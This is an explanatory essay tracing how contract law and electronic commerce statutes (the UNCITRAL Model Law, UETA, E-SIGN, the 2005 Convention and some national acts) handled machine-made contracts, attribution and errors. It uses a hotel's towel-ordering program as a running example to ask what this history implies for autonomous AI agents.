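# What the history of electronic commerce law predicts for rules on autonomous AI agents

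## How contract law treated machines before the electronic commerce statutes (to 1995)

Electronic commerce law is the body of model laws, statutes and court decisions that governs contracts made through computers. Its main texts date from 1996 onwards. Lawmakers recognised in these texts that a contract can be valid even if a machine made it. They left most of the consequences (whose contract it is, who is responsible for a mistake, who pays) to existing law and to judges. Did that approach work, and would it work again for AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that search, negotiate and buy through many steps they choose themselves?

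Before 1996, courts in England and the United States had decided a few disputes over machines that issued tickets, renewed insurance and took orders. Businesses whose computers traded with one another had set their own rules by private contract. Both the courts and the businesses used ordinary contract law.

### The ideas the courts started from

A contract normally forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. In its 2024 text on automated contracting, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) described offer and acceptance as expressions of will that the parties communicate to each other. A wholesaler's price list usually only invites customers to make offers. A customer who orders ten crates at the listed price makes the offer, and the wholesaler accepts by agreeing or, often, by shipping the crates.

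Courts cannot observe private intentions, so they apply an objective test of agreement: what would a reasonable person in the other party's position have understood from the words and conduct? They disregard private reservations. A man who signs away his farm as a joke is bound by the sale if the buyer had good reason to take him seriously. The test suits machines fairly well because it depends on outward signs.

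Agency law fits computers badly. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, and who can bind the principal within the authority given. A computer cannot agree to act for anybody, so it cannot be an agent in this sense, even if it does similar work. An agent's actual authority is what the principal has granted, as when a café owner tells her manager to spend up to $5,000 on chairs. Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If the owner has paid for the manager's $20,000 orders for years, a supplier who doesn't know about the new limit can hold her to another order of that size. An agent's knowledge can also count as the principal's.

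Attribution is the narrower question of who counts as having sent a message or taken an action. If a dismissed clerk sends an order under the company's code, a rule of attribution determines whether the company has ordered anything. A unilateral mistake is a mistake by only one party. A dealer who means to ask $9,000 for a car but types $900 is usually bound by the lower price, but he may escape the contract if the buyer knew of the mistake or, in some legal systems, should have known.

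Contract law enforces duties people have agreed to, while tort law imposes duties regardless of agreement, such as taking care not to injure others. A haulier breaks a contract by delivering late, but commits a tort by carelessly running over a cyclist. One dispute can involve both kinds of law, as happened after an accident in a London car park in 1964.

### A ticket machine, an insurer's computer and an order line

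Francis Thornton drove into an automatic multi-storey car park that had no attendant. A notice outside gave the charges and the words "All cars parked at owner's risk". As he drove up, a traffic light turned from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. When he returned three hours later, he was severely injured in an accident beside his car. The trial judge found him and the garage equally to blame and awarded him £3,637.

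The garage admitted its share of the fault but argued that its conditions excluded liability for injury to customers. The ticket referred to conditions displayed on the premises, which were on a pillar inside. The tort claim therefore depended on whether those conditions had become part of the contract.

In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), all three judges of the England and Wales Court of Appeal found for Thornton, the customer. Lord Denning reached that result by deciding when a machine's owner makes a contract. Earlier courts had treated a railway ticket as an offer that the passenger accepted by keeping it, on the theory that he could hand it back to the clerk. Denning called that a fiction even where there was a clerk, and thought it failed entirely with a machine, since the customer "may protest to the machine, even swear at it" without effect. He reasoned that the contract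 is made earlier. The owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in the slot or, in this case, by driving up and turning the light green. A ticket issued afterwards comes too late to add terms.

On Lord Denning's analysis, the machine decides nothing, because the proprietor has already made the offer to anyone who might turn up. Neither of the other judges went so far. Lord Justice Megaw reserved his opinion on when the contract was concluded, and Sir Gordon Willmer declined to say more about a question he considered difficult. All three agreed that the garage had not given fair notice of an unusual condition in time. Megaw pictured drivers blocking the entrance with their cars while they looked for the notices. Willmer distinguished the case because a machine had issued the ticket, and the customer could not refuse it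 as he could, at least in theory, refuse one from a person.

About a year later, in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), a US federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, dealt with a computer that had reinstated an insurance policy when its owner plainly did not want it to. Bockhorst's car insurance had lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on October 4 he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' cover to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him what had happened. Dame collected the cheque at about 1 p.m. and forwarded it to the regional office without mentioning the accident or the time he had collected it. Staff there entered the payment in the ordinary way. The computer, which had neither fact in its records, issued a notice reinstating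 the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 45 minutes before the accident.

State Farm argued that it had never waived its right to refuse cover. A waiver under Kansas law required a party who knew all the facts to give up a known right intentionally, and the company said that the "unyielding and unimaginative processes of a computer" could not meet that test. The Tenth Circuit disagreed on both knowledge and intention. The claims adjuster and his superintendent knew about the accident by October 6, and the notice did not go out until October 10. The company could not separate what its claims staff knew from what its policy staff did. The output was also avoidable. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm conceded that nobody would have put the payment into the computer if Dame had reported the accident, and that the policy would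 have restarted at the right time if he had reported the hour.

That sentence is broader than the case required. State Farm's employees had four days to stop the notice, and then took more than five weeks to tell Bockhorst he had no coverage. The court did not have to decide the legal effect of a machine's commitment when nobody at the company knows anything is wrong, a situation that is more likely once machines run unattended.

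In the third case a customer again wanted the machine's output to bind its owner, but this time the owner won. Lederle Laboratories, a drug manufacturer, planned to raise the price of its DTP vaccine to $171 a vial on May 20, 1986, to cover the cost of insuring itself against lawsuits. Corinthian Pharmaceutical, a distributor, learned of the increase on May 19. That day it rang Lederle's computerised ordering system, Telgo, ordered 1,000 vials and received a tracking number. In the previous year or so it had never ordered more than 100 at a time. It then confirmed in writing that it expected the lower price of $64.32. Lederle sent 50 vials at that price and offered the rest at $171. Corinthian sued for the other 950.

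In *Corinthian Pharmaceutical v. Lederle Laboratories* (1989), Judge McKinney of the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana applied the ordinary rules of offer and acceptance. Lederle's price lists were invitations to make offers, so the telephone order was the first offer. The tracking number that Lederle's computer gave in reply did not accept it, because an "automated, ministerial act" of that kind cannot be an acceptance. The judge relied on earlier decisions about sellers who had merely logged or acknowledged a purchase order, so the fact that a computer had replied mattered less than how little the reply meant. Under Lederle's price lists, every order was also subject to acceptance at its home office. He treated the shipment of 50 vials as a favour to the customer, coupled with a counter-offer for the rest.

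Together, the three decisions treat a machine as a tool and its output as the act of whoever put it to work. No judge stated this as a general rule, and three cases, one of them from a trial court, are weak support for one. But this treatment explains why the machine's owner lost twice and won once. A sensible customer would have taken the garage's green light as an invitation to come in on the advertised terms, State Farm's notice as a renewed policy, and Lederle's number as a receipt. The courts held each owner to that meaning, which is the objective test applied to a device.

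The tool rule assumes that a person decided in advance what the machine would do. Denning's proprietor has settled his whole offer before the motorist arrives. The judge in *Corinthian* called the reply "ministerial", a lawyer's word for an act that involves no discretion. Murrah stated the assumption outright when he wrote that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers supply. That described an insurer's computer in 1969 fairly well. If nobody settled a machine's response beforehand, a court can still hold the user responsible, but it needs a different reason.

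### When there was a computer at both ends

By the late 1980s, machines were also exchanging business documents with each other, through electronic data interchange (EDI). EDI uses a standard format that each computer can process directly. A purchase order, invoice or shipping notice has a fixed layout, much like a printed form, and goes either straight to the trading partner's computer or through a service provider that keeps electronic mailboxes. Ritter (1992), in *Defining International Electronic Commerce*, wrote that thousands of businesses were already trading electronically. He also observed that commercial law tends to follow practice. American banks, for example, were moving more than a trillion dollars a day electronically before any uniform law covered the transfers.

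The UNCITRAL secretariat (1990) noted that courts had long accepted that people could express their will through distant machines, because humans closely controlled those machines. It saw that electronic data interchange (EDI) weakened this reasoning by making it possible to automate the decision as well as the message. A buyer's computer could send an order when certain conditions arose, and a seller's computer could act on it, with no person involved at either end. The result might be a contract that neither company intended, and the companies might not notice the error until the goods had moved.

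UNCITRAL offered two grounds for holding the buyer bound even though contracts need consent. The buyer had assumed a risk by installing an automatic ordering system, or, under some national laws, the message expressed an apparent will on which the seller could rely. The first ground applies even if nobody foresaw the particular order, so it covers more cases than the reasoning in *Bockhorst*. But national laws differed greatly on who should bear the consequences of an error, and some let a sender who was not at fault prove what it had really meant. The secretariat advised parties to settle the matter by agreement beforehand.

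Many companies were already doing so, at first because laws in many countries still required paper and signatures for certain transactions. In the United States, a sale of goods for $500 or more was unenforceable without a signed writing, and no court had yet ruled on whether an EDI message counted as one. Trading partners therefore signed a single paper contract, called a trading partner agreement or interchange agreement, in which they promised to treat their later electronic messages as signed writings. They could also include other terms in that contract.

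The American Bar Association's *Model Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* of 1990 is the most fully explained of these texts. An association task force drafted it for companies, not consumers, that bought and sold goods within the United States. *The Commercial Use of Electronic Data Interchange*, by Fry, Boss and colleagues, contains the model and a report recommending that EDI users adopt an agreement with uniform provisions. The US delegation had already circulated the form to a UN working party on trade procedures, as the American Bar Association's *Legal aspects of electronic data interchange* (1989).

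The agreement covers attribution in a few lines. Each company adopts a code as its signature and agrees that the code on a message is enough to verify where the message came from. The supplier need not ask which employee sent the order, or whether any employee did. In exchange, each company must use security procedures reasonably sufficient to ensure that its transmissions are authorised, and the drafters warned that a company that failed to do so might be liable for unauthorised messages. An optional clause makes each company responsible for its own service provider's failures, or makes the sender responsible if both use the same provider.

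The drafters distinguished acknowledging a message from accepting an order, the distinction Judge McKinney had needed in the vaccine case. A "functional acknowledgement" confirms only that a message has arrived complete and in the right format. If the parties require an "acceptance document" for orders, no obligation arises until that separate message is accessible on the computer the buyer designated to receive it. If an order stays open for ten days and the acceptance is sent in time but arrives on the eleventh, there is no contract. A computer may send either reply without human involvement, so the drafters told lawyers to check what level of human approval their clients wanted before a system could send one.

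The model covered errors less fully. A company that receives a garbled message must promptly tell the sender, or the sender's record of the contents prevails. The drafters left messages that are legible but wrong to the ordinary law of mistake. They gave the example of a customer that has never ordered more than 200 pencils and now orders 200,000. That order is not garbled, they wrote, because the supplier can set up a procedure for reviewing and rejecting what it receives. This was the kind of error that UNCITRAL had worried about, where the message arrives intact but does not reflect what its sender wanted.

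Other drafters chose differently. UNCITRAL's *Electronic data interchange* (1991) compares twelve agreements and guidelines, including a South African draft that bound each party to every trade message originating from the network under its control. That draft also put the risk of faulty transmission on the sender, unless the error was reasonably obvious and the recipient should have detected it, or someone had skipped the agreed checks. A European Commission draft made each party liable for direct damage, but not knock-on losses, from any failure, delay or error in sending, receiving or acting on a message. The parties also gave up any right to challenge a transaction solely because it arose from the operation of an information system. Legislators later adopted much the same idea as the principle of non-discrimination.

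Private contracts had thus settled attribution, and much of the law on error, before any electronic commerce statute did. The forms also lasted. NAESB's *Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* (1998), a standard form for the US gas industry, opens with almost the same recital as the bar association's model.

Electronic data interchange (EDI) produced very little case law. A French study summarised by UNCITRAL and research by the American Bar Association both found hardly any EDI disputes in court. Most users were long-standing trading partners who considered lawsuits a wasteful way to settle disagreements and the courts too unpredictable. Because the first businesses to automate their contracts brought so few cases, there is reason to doubt that judges will work out the rules for AI agents case by case.

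The French authors nevertheless advised legislators not to change the law of evidence until more was known about how courts would treat electronic records under the existing rules. They also advised against a "technological statute" that defined acceptable methods by technical standards, because the standards would soon be out of date. Trading partner agreements, however well drafted, bound only the companies that signed them. They worked inside a closed network of companies that had dealt with each other for years, but UNCITRAL thought them unlikely to work in an open one, where a message might come from a stranger. A large company might also use its standard form to shift the risks onto a small supplier. The secretariat concluded that electronic trade needed a general framework of basic legal rules. UNCITRAL's record of its 1996 session shows that the text its member states took up that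 year still had electronic data interchange in its title.

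## What the first model laws and statutes settled (1996 to 2005)

UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Electronic Commerce on June 12, 1996. A model law is a text that an international or national body writes for legislatures to enact, and it has no force until they do. In July 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) for each US state to adopt. Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in June 2000. In November 2005 the United Nations adopted a treaty, the Electronic Communications Convention.

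The four texts overlap, and the differences are easiest to see by applying each one to the same dispute. Suppose a hotel group uses a program that tracks its stock and orders linen. One night the program orders 4,000 towels, ten times what the hotels need, and the supplier's computer confirms the order. The group refuses to pay. It could argue that two computers cannot make a contract, that the order was not its own, or that the order was a mistake.

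### A contract that no person reviewed

The argument that computers cannot make a contract fails under all four texts. The Model Law applies to "data messages", meaning information generated, sent, received or stored by electronic or similar means. Article 5 sets out the principle of non-discrimination, under which a court may not refuse legal effect to information "solely on the grounds" that it is in this form. Article 11 applies the principle to contracts. The parties may make and accept an offer by data message, and a court may not refuse to enforce the contract solely because they did so.

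The word "solely" makes the principle narrower than it looks. If the supplier never accepted the hotel's order, there is no contract, just as there would be none on paper. In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (1999) warned readers not to treat article 5 as establishing that any particular message is valid. It also explained that article 11 was needed partly because some messages come from computers "without immediate human intervention", which had raised doubts about whether the parties had expressed any intention. But article 11 mentions only the form of the message, so it only indirectly answers a hotel's objection that nobody decided to buy the towels.

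Whether an acknowledgement such as the supplier's automatic confirmation also accepts an offer is a separate question, which Article 14 of the Model Law leaves to national contract law. Judge McKinney could therefore have decided the vaccine case the same way under the Model Law.

UETA defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated tool that someone uses "independently" to start an action or answer electronic records, without an individual checking or stepping in. The official comments call it a tool of the person who uses it, and despite the name it is not an agent in the sense of agency law. Under section 14(1), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached. According to the comment on that section, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". On this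 view, the hotel group intended to buy towels when it started using the program, although it had no particular order in mind.

Under section 14(2), a person can form a contract by dealing with a machine if she does something she is free to refuse to do and has reason to know that it will make the machine complete the transaction. In the comments' example, a website tells visitors they may use its information only for personal purposes and asks them to click "I agree". A visitor who clicks and then uses the information for something else has broken her agreement. If the site had let her in without asking her to agree, there might be no contract. Sections 14(1) and 14(2) both provide that a contract "may be formed", so the ordinary rules still decide whether one was, and under section 14(3) they also decide its terms. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically,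 though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

The 2005 treaty covers only contracts between parties with places of business in different countries, and it excludes purchases for personal, family or household use. UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) contains the treaty and an explanatory note. Article 12 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no natural person reviewed each action of an automated message system or the resulting contract. It applies whether one side or both sides used such a system. Of the two UN texts, only the treaty explicitly answers the hotel's objection.

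Article 11 of the Convention treats a web page that offers goods to anyone who visits as an invitation to make offers, even if visitors can order through it, unless the owner clearly indicates an intention to be bound. Lord Denning, by contrast, had treated the owner of a ticket machine as making a standing offer that the motorist accepted. Under article 11 the customer usually makes the offer, so a supplier with 500 towels is not bound merely because someone orders 4,000. It can still be bound if its computer accepts the order.

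### Whose message it was

The hotel group might accept that machines can make contracts but deny that this order was its own. Article 13 of the Model Law has the most detailed rules on attribution. A message is the originator's if the originator, roughly the person it appears to come from, sent it. It also counts as the originator's if an authorised person sent it, or if it came from an information system "programmed by, or on behalf of, the originator to operate automatically". The last rule covers the towel order.

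The rule is stricter for programs than for people. A human sender's message counts as the hotel's only if that person had authority "in respect of that data message". A clerk who had permission to buy 400 towels and ordered 4,000 may have exceeded her authority, and the supplier would then have to rely on apparent authority or some other doctrine. Article 13 sets no such limit for programs. If the supplier shows that the hotel had the system programmed to operate automatically, the order is attributed to the hotel even if the hotel never wanted it.

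The wording of article 13 suits a company with its own software better than one that rents a system from a provider, because a provider that builds one product for thousands of customers does not obviously program it "on behalf of" each of them. UNCITRAL's guide instead attributes an automatic message to the legal entity on whose behalf the computer is *operated*, which would be the user. A court would probably hold the user to the message under either wording, but a legislature that copied only article 13 did not enact the guide's clearer wording.

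The rest of article 13 deals mainly with impostors, such as a dismissed clerk who still has the hotel's code. The supplier may treat the clerk's order as the hotel's if it properly applied a checking procedure that the hotel had agreed to, or if the clerk's relationship with the hotel or its agent gave him access to the hotel's method of identifying its messages. The supplier loses this protection once the hotel has told it that the order is not genuine and the supplier has had reasonable time to react. A just-in-time supplier, for example, needs time to adjust its production.

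A supplier that relies only on the clerk's access to the code also loses protection if it knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the order was not the hotel's. This exception does not apply if the supplier followed the agreed procedure. The guide acknowledges the odd result that a supplier could then rely on a message it knew to be false. The drafters accepted that risk to keep agreed procedures dependable. Trading partners can change any of these rules by contract.

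Under section 9 of UETA, attribution is a question of proof. An electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the supplier may show this in any way. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explained in its comments that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the towel order, a computer programmed to order goods when it receives certain stock information issues a purchase order in its owner's name.

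UETA and the Model Law treat the dismissed clerk's order differently. Under UETA, a successful code check is only evidence, and its weight depends on how strong the procedure is. The check may help the supplier answer a claim that a hacker sent the order. But if the evidence shows that the clerk sent it without permission, the supplier needs a rule outside UETA, such as apparent authority, to bind the hotel. The Model Law would let the supplier rely on the check itself.

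Under section 101(h) of E-SIGN, which appears as section 7001(h) in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The section gives no test for deciding when an action is attributable. E-SIGN also leaves existing rights and obligations unchanged, except for requirements that contracts or records be written, signed or on paper.

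A lawyer who wants to know when an action is "legally attributable" must therefore look elsewhere, usually to state law. In most states that means section 9 of UETA, but UETA's introduction says that law outside the act governs attribution. The same introduction says much more firmly that the actions of machines "will bind the user of the machine" whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction. The supplier would most like to quote that rule, but it does not appear in the act's operative text.

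The 2005 Convention has no article on attribution. UNCITRAL instead repeated in the explanatory note that a computer's messages come from the legal entity on whose behalf someone operates it, and that other law governs questions of agency.

### Mistakes by people and mistakes by machines

The hotel's remaining argument is that it never meant to order 4,000 towels. Under article 13(5) of the Model Law, the supplier may treat the message it received as the one the hotel intended to send, unless it knew, or should have known, that transmission had introduced an error. If the hotel's program ordered 400 and a network fault added a zero, a supplier that had never sold the group more than 500 might well lose that right.

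But the exception does not cover an error that the program itself made, because the message arrived exactly as the program sent it. Article 13(5) is probably not meant to let a supplier who suspected a fault hold the hotel to the order, although its literal wording would. According to the guide, national law decides the legal consequences of a message after attribution, and UNCITRAL later wrote that the Model Law does not deal with the effects of mistake in electronic contracting. The hotel can therefore still argue unilateral mistake under ordinary contract law. Article 13(6) has a similar rule for duplicates. If the program sends the same order twice, the supplier may treat it as two orders unless it knew or should have known that the second was a duplicate.

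Section 10 of UETA goes further, but only for some mistakes. Its first rule, section 10(1), applies when the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the hotel and the supplier agree that every order will carry a check figure, which the supplier will compare with the quantity. The hotel includes the figure, the quantity changes from 400 to 4,000 in transmission, and the supplier skips the comparison. The hotel may avoid the order because the supplier would have caught the error by making the agreed comparison. The rule covers both human and machine errors that the agreed procedure would have detected.

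Section 10(2) protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose the owner of a small guest house orders towels on a supplier's website, types 4,000 instead of 400, and the site accepts the order at once. She can cancel the order if the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error and she meets three conditions. When she learns of the error, she must promptly tell the supplier about it and say that she did not intend to be bound. She must take reasonable steps to return the towels, or destroy them if the supplier tells her to. She must also not have used the towels or benefited from them. The supplier cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

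The business can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen. Section 10(2) does not apply if the owner had a chance to see and correct the quantity, even if she clicked straight past the screen. The comments present this as an incentive for businesses to build in these checks. They also point out that the section cannot undo some mistaken purchases, such as information, because the buyer has already benefited from having access to it.

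A person whose own machine makes the mistake gets no such relief. If the guest-house owner sends a purchasing program to the site and the program orders 4,000 towels, section 10(2) does not help her. It does not help the supplier either if its pricing software lists $20 towels at $2. The comments call this kind of mistake a "system error", which is governed by section 10(1) if the parties had agreed on a procedure, and otherwise by the general law of mistake. The section also seems not to apply if the owner gives her own program the wrong number, because it requires an error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent. A shopper who delegates ordering to a program therefore gives up a statutory protection, probably without knowing it.

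The law of mistake may be a poor substitute where it requires proof of what the other side knew or should have known. In its note on the 2005 Convention, UNCITRAL described such knowledge as almost impossible to prove when the other side's process is automated. A sales clerk who saw an order for 4,000 towels from a hotel that normally buys 400 might have called to check. If only a computer processed the order, the hotel must persuade a court that the supplier should have known of the mistake even though nobody there saw the order.

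UNCITRAL gave this difficulty as one reason for including article 14 in the Convention. The article is similar to section 10(2), but some differences would affect the towel order. It applies when a natural person makes an "input error", typically a typing mistake, while dealing with another party's automated message system that gives no chance to correct it. An employer can rely on the article if its employee made the error, so it would help the hotel group if one of its buyers had mistyped the quantity. The group would have to give notice as soon as possible and must not have received any material benefit from the goods.

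The remedy is to withdraw the part of the message that contains the error. If the buyer had ordered 4,000 towels and 50 bathrobes, the group could withdraw the order for towels and keep the one for bathrobes. It could not insist on changing 4,000 to 400, because the Convention gives no right to correct an order. Businesses may exclude article 14 by agreement, but UETA does not let them exclude section 10(2). Like its American counterpart, the article gives no remedy to a party whose own system went wrong. UNCITRAL thought that the operator should generally be responsible for such errors, but left any exceptions to the courts.

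### South Africa and Uganda made human review matter

Some legislatures added rules of their own. Section 20 of South Africa's *Electronic Communications and Transactions Act* (2002), on automated transactions, begins much like UETA. Under the wording given in Acts Online's *Automated transactions* (2002), a party that uses an electronic agent to form an agreement is presumed to be bound by the agreement's terms, whether or not that party reviewed them. But a party that deals with an electronic agent is not bound unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed the terms before the agreement was formed.

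The test is whether a person could have read the terms. A customer is bound even if they ignore the conditions on the screen, unless the supplier never displayed them. This works well enough for a person using a website, and it applies online the point on which Thornton won his case against the car park. A separate provision in the same section gives relief for a natural person's own material error, on conditions similar to those in section 10(2) of UETA.

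The review rule is harder to apply when both sides use programs. The hotel group uses its own electronic agent but also deals with the supplier's, and the presumption against the user is expressly subject to the review rule. If the supplier had published its terms in advance, a person at the hotel could have read them. But if the two programs settled the price and delivery date in a second, nobody could have reviewed those terms before the agreement existed. Either side might then claim not to be bound by them. A court could avoid that result by reading "capable" generously, for instance by asking whether the hotel could have set its program to pause for approval. The Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Electronic Communications & Transactions Bill* records an objection, made in committee, that provisions about natural persons did not belong in a clause on automated transactions.

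Uganda adopted almost the same review rule nine years later in its *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011). Under the act's provision on errors, as printed, no contract forms when a person deals directly with another party's electronic agent and "the electronic agent makes a material error" in creating a data message, unless several conditions are met. These conditions, which include returning any goods received and not having benefited from them, make sense for a customer who wants to undo her own mistake, but very little sense as ways to save a contract after a machine's mistake. The most likely explanation is that the drafters garbled a rule about human error. As worded, though, the act gives a person a defence when the other side's machine makes an error, which none of the four main texts does.

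### How widely the texts spread

UNCITRAL lists legislation based on or influenced by the 1996 Model Law in 88 states and 171 jurisdictions. The second figure is larger because it counts the parts of federal countries separately, along with territories such as Bermuda and the Isle of Man. The list includes China, India, Mexico and South Africa, but not Germany or Japan. "Influenced by" covers a good deal of variation, and UNCITRAL warns that any country may have departed from the text. The count shows how widely the basic approach spread, but article 13 may not be law in all 88 states.

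The same list shows that every US state except New York has enacted UETA, as have the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Thirty-eight states had done so by the end of 2001, and the last two were Washington in 2020 and Illinois in 2021. Under the U.S. Code, a state that adopts the official version of UETA can displace E-SIGN's general rules in its own law, so the federal rule on electronic agents matters most in New York.

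Fewer countries joined the treaty. UNCITRAL lists 21 parties to the 2005 Convention, including Singapore, Russia and the Philippines. China and South Korea signed it but have not ratified it, and the United States is not on the list. The Convention first took effect in March 2013. More than 30 states, however, have copied substantive provisions from it into their own statutes. The texts are still in use, and UNCITRAL (2026) describes its secretariat's work to combine those on electronic commerce into a single legislative text.

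The table lists the questions that a dispute like the hotel's can raise, with the answers in these texts and the points they leave to other law.

| Question | Answer in the texts | Left to other law |
|---|---|---|
| Can a party escape because a machine made the contract? | No, not for that reason alone (Model Law, articles 5 and 11; UETA, section 14; E-SIGN, section 101(h); Convention, article 12) | Whether there was a matching offer and acceptance |
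| Does an automatic acknowledgement accept an order? | It shows only that the order arrived (Model Law, article 14; UETA, section 15(f)) | Whether the reply also amounted to an acceptance |
| Whose message is it if a program sent it? | The person who had the system programmed (Model Law, article 13); the person whose act it was, including acts of that person's electronic agent (UETA, section 9 and comment) | When an action is "legally attributable" under E-SIGN; attribution under the Convention |
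| What if an impostor used a valid code? | The recipient can often rely on the message (Model Law, article 13); the code is only evidence (UETA, section 9) | Apparent authority and the rest of agency law |
| What if a person mistypes when dealing with a machine? | The person can undo the error if the machine gave no chance to correct it (UETA, section 10(2); Convention, article 14) | Errors made despite a confirmation screen |
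| What if the machine itself makes the mistake? | Relief only if the other party skipped an agreed check that would have caught it (UETA, section 10(1)); possibly no contract in Uganda | Every other machine error, under the law of mistake |
| What does a company "know" if only its computer saw the order? | No answer | Whether the company should have known of a mistake |
| What if a program goes beyond what its user wanted? | No separate rule; the message still counts as the user's under article 13 of the Model Law | Whether any limit like an agent's authority applies |
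| Does the user or the provider pay for faulty software? | No answer | The contract between them, and tort law |
| Which terms are part of the contract? | Only terms that a person could have reviewed, for those dealing with an electronic agent in South Africa and Uganda | The terms of the contract everywhere else |

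## Why the drafters left autonomy to the courts (1996 to 2005)

Many of the questions in the right-hand column become harder if the hotel's program chooses its own orders instead of following a stock formula. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafted UETA, considered such programs in its official comment on the definition of an electronic agent. It wrote that the act assumes a program that can work only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming", but that artificial intelligence might, within the act's useful life, produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". If that happened, courts could construe the definition accordingly.

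The drafters took their idea of an autonomous program from *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996), by the legal scholars Tom Allen and Robin Widdison. The article describes a computer that learns from experience, changes its own instructions and devises new ones. It also discusses whether the law should treat a computer as a person, so the drafters probably knew of the more radical ideas of the time.

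### What the comment left for a judge to do

A judge who interprets the definition of "electronic agent" decides only whether an AI agent meets it. If it does, section 14 applies, and the hotel can't escape the contract merely because nobody reviewed the order. If it doesn't, the supplier must show under ordinary contract law that the hotel agreed to buy. Neither answer settles who bears the loss when a program working as designed buys 4,000 towels the hotel didn't want.

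The comment also weakens its own reasoning. The drafters held the user of a tool responsible because a tool has "no independent volition of its own". That is less obviously true of a program that rewrites its own instructions, and the drafters gave no other reason for holding the program's user responsible.

UNCITRAL gave courts slightly more help. Its guide to the 1996 Model Law treats users as responsible for their systems' automatic messages, with no exception for messages nobody expected. But the explanatory note to its 2005 Convention accepts that a different result may be justified if a system produces an erroneous message in a way its operator could not reasonably have anticipated. Courts could consider how much control the operator had over the software, which would favour a hotel that rents its purchasing program over one that wrote its own. However, the note concerns erroneous messages,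 and it is not clear that an order is erroneous if the program worked as designed.

Canadian drafters faced the same problem. The Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which writes model statutes for the provinces, considered whose intention lies behind a contract made by a machine, according to the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. The law professor Ian Kerr, who wrote a study paper for the project, later recalled in a piece published by the University of Ottawa that the working group had debated whether electronic agents were mere instruments or something more. The annotations to the group's 1999 draft call an electronic agent "a tool, not an agent in law". In *Spirits in a Material World*, Kerr (1999) wrote that the drafters had avoided the subject of machines' mistakes altogether because they wanted a straightforward statute.

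### Making the user responsible, with exceptions

A simple alternative was to hold the user responsible but allow some defences. TinyFish, an AI company, reports in an unsigned commentary that a working group proposed this to the UETA drafters in a preliminary memorandum. An electronic agent's operations would count as the user's acts, with defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The commentary is weak evidence because it does not identify the working group or explain why the drafters left the defences out. It shows at most that the drafters had heard the objection to strict attribution before they finished.

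The hotel could plead malfunction if a bug added a zero to the order, and hijacking if an intruder took over the program. It could plead lack of authority if it had set a limit of 500 towels and the program exceeded it. It could plead unpredictable operation if the program worked properly but forecast a shortage that no one at the hotel would have expected.

That last defence would cause the most trouble. A supplier can't inspect the hotel's software, so it could lose any sale for a reason it couldn't detect. The defence would also cover much of what makes an autonomous program useful, since people use one partly to find purchases they wouldn't have thought of. A narrower version might have released the hotel only if the supplier had reason to doubt the order.

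Under UETA, parties can argue that an intruder or a bug was responsible, although the act does not list either as a defence. It also has no express defence for a program that simply exceeded its limits.

Australia may have come closer to protecting users whose programs exceeded their authority. Kerr recounts that an expert group advising the government rejected the Model Law's wording on systems "programmed" to operate automatically, though the government's explanatory paper gave no reason. Under section 15(1) of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, the test is whether the supposed sender sent the message or authorised it. If the section covers messages sent by programs, a user could avoid being bound by a message the program had no authority to send. Kerr admired this idea but was not sure the section covered such messages.

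### The statute with detailed rules

The most ambitious American attempt was the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a proposed law for contracts involving software and other digital information. The uniform law commissioners approved it in July 1999, at the same Denver meeting where they approved UETA. They were evidently willing to write specific rules for electronic agents, at least for one industry.

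Under the 1999 draft that Kerr analysed, a user was bound by an electronic agent's operations even if no individual knew about them. To show its user's agreement to a set of terms, a program had to have an opportunity to review them and then do something that, in the circumstances, indicated acceptance. Two electronic agents could form a contract unless their operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake or the like". This exception gave people whose own machines went wrong some protection, which section 10(2) of UETA does not give them.

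Kerr thought the exception for electronic mistake extremely important and found nothing like it in the other proposals, but he pointed out that the draft never defined the term. A bug would presumably qualify, but it was unclear whether a bad forecast would. Another section held users to whatever bound them "under the law of agency or other law", but did not specify which agency rules applied to a machine that could not be an agent. Courts would have had to settle both points, even under this detailed statute.

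The courts got little chance to settle the question of autonomy under the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). The act began as Article 2B of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the uniform law commissioners maintain jointly with the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics. According to the Association of Corporate Counsel, the Institute had reservations about some of the draft's key provisions and about its "overall clarity and coherence". On April 7, 1999, the two bodies announced that the text would leave the Code and become a separate act. Virginia and Maryland enacted it in 2000. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed what lawyers called bomb-shelter laws, which protected their residents from contracts that chose UCITA as the governing law. LawJournalNewsletters' *Developments of Note* (2003) reported that the commissioners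 withdrew their support on July 31, 2003, citing a lack of acceptance and widespread political opposition.

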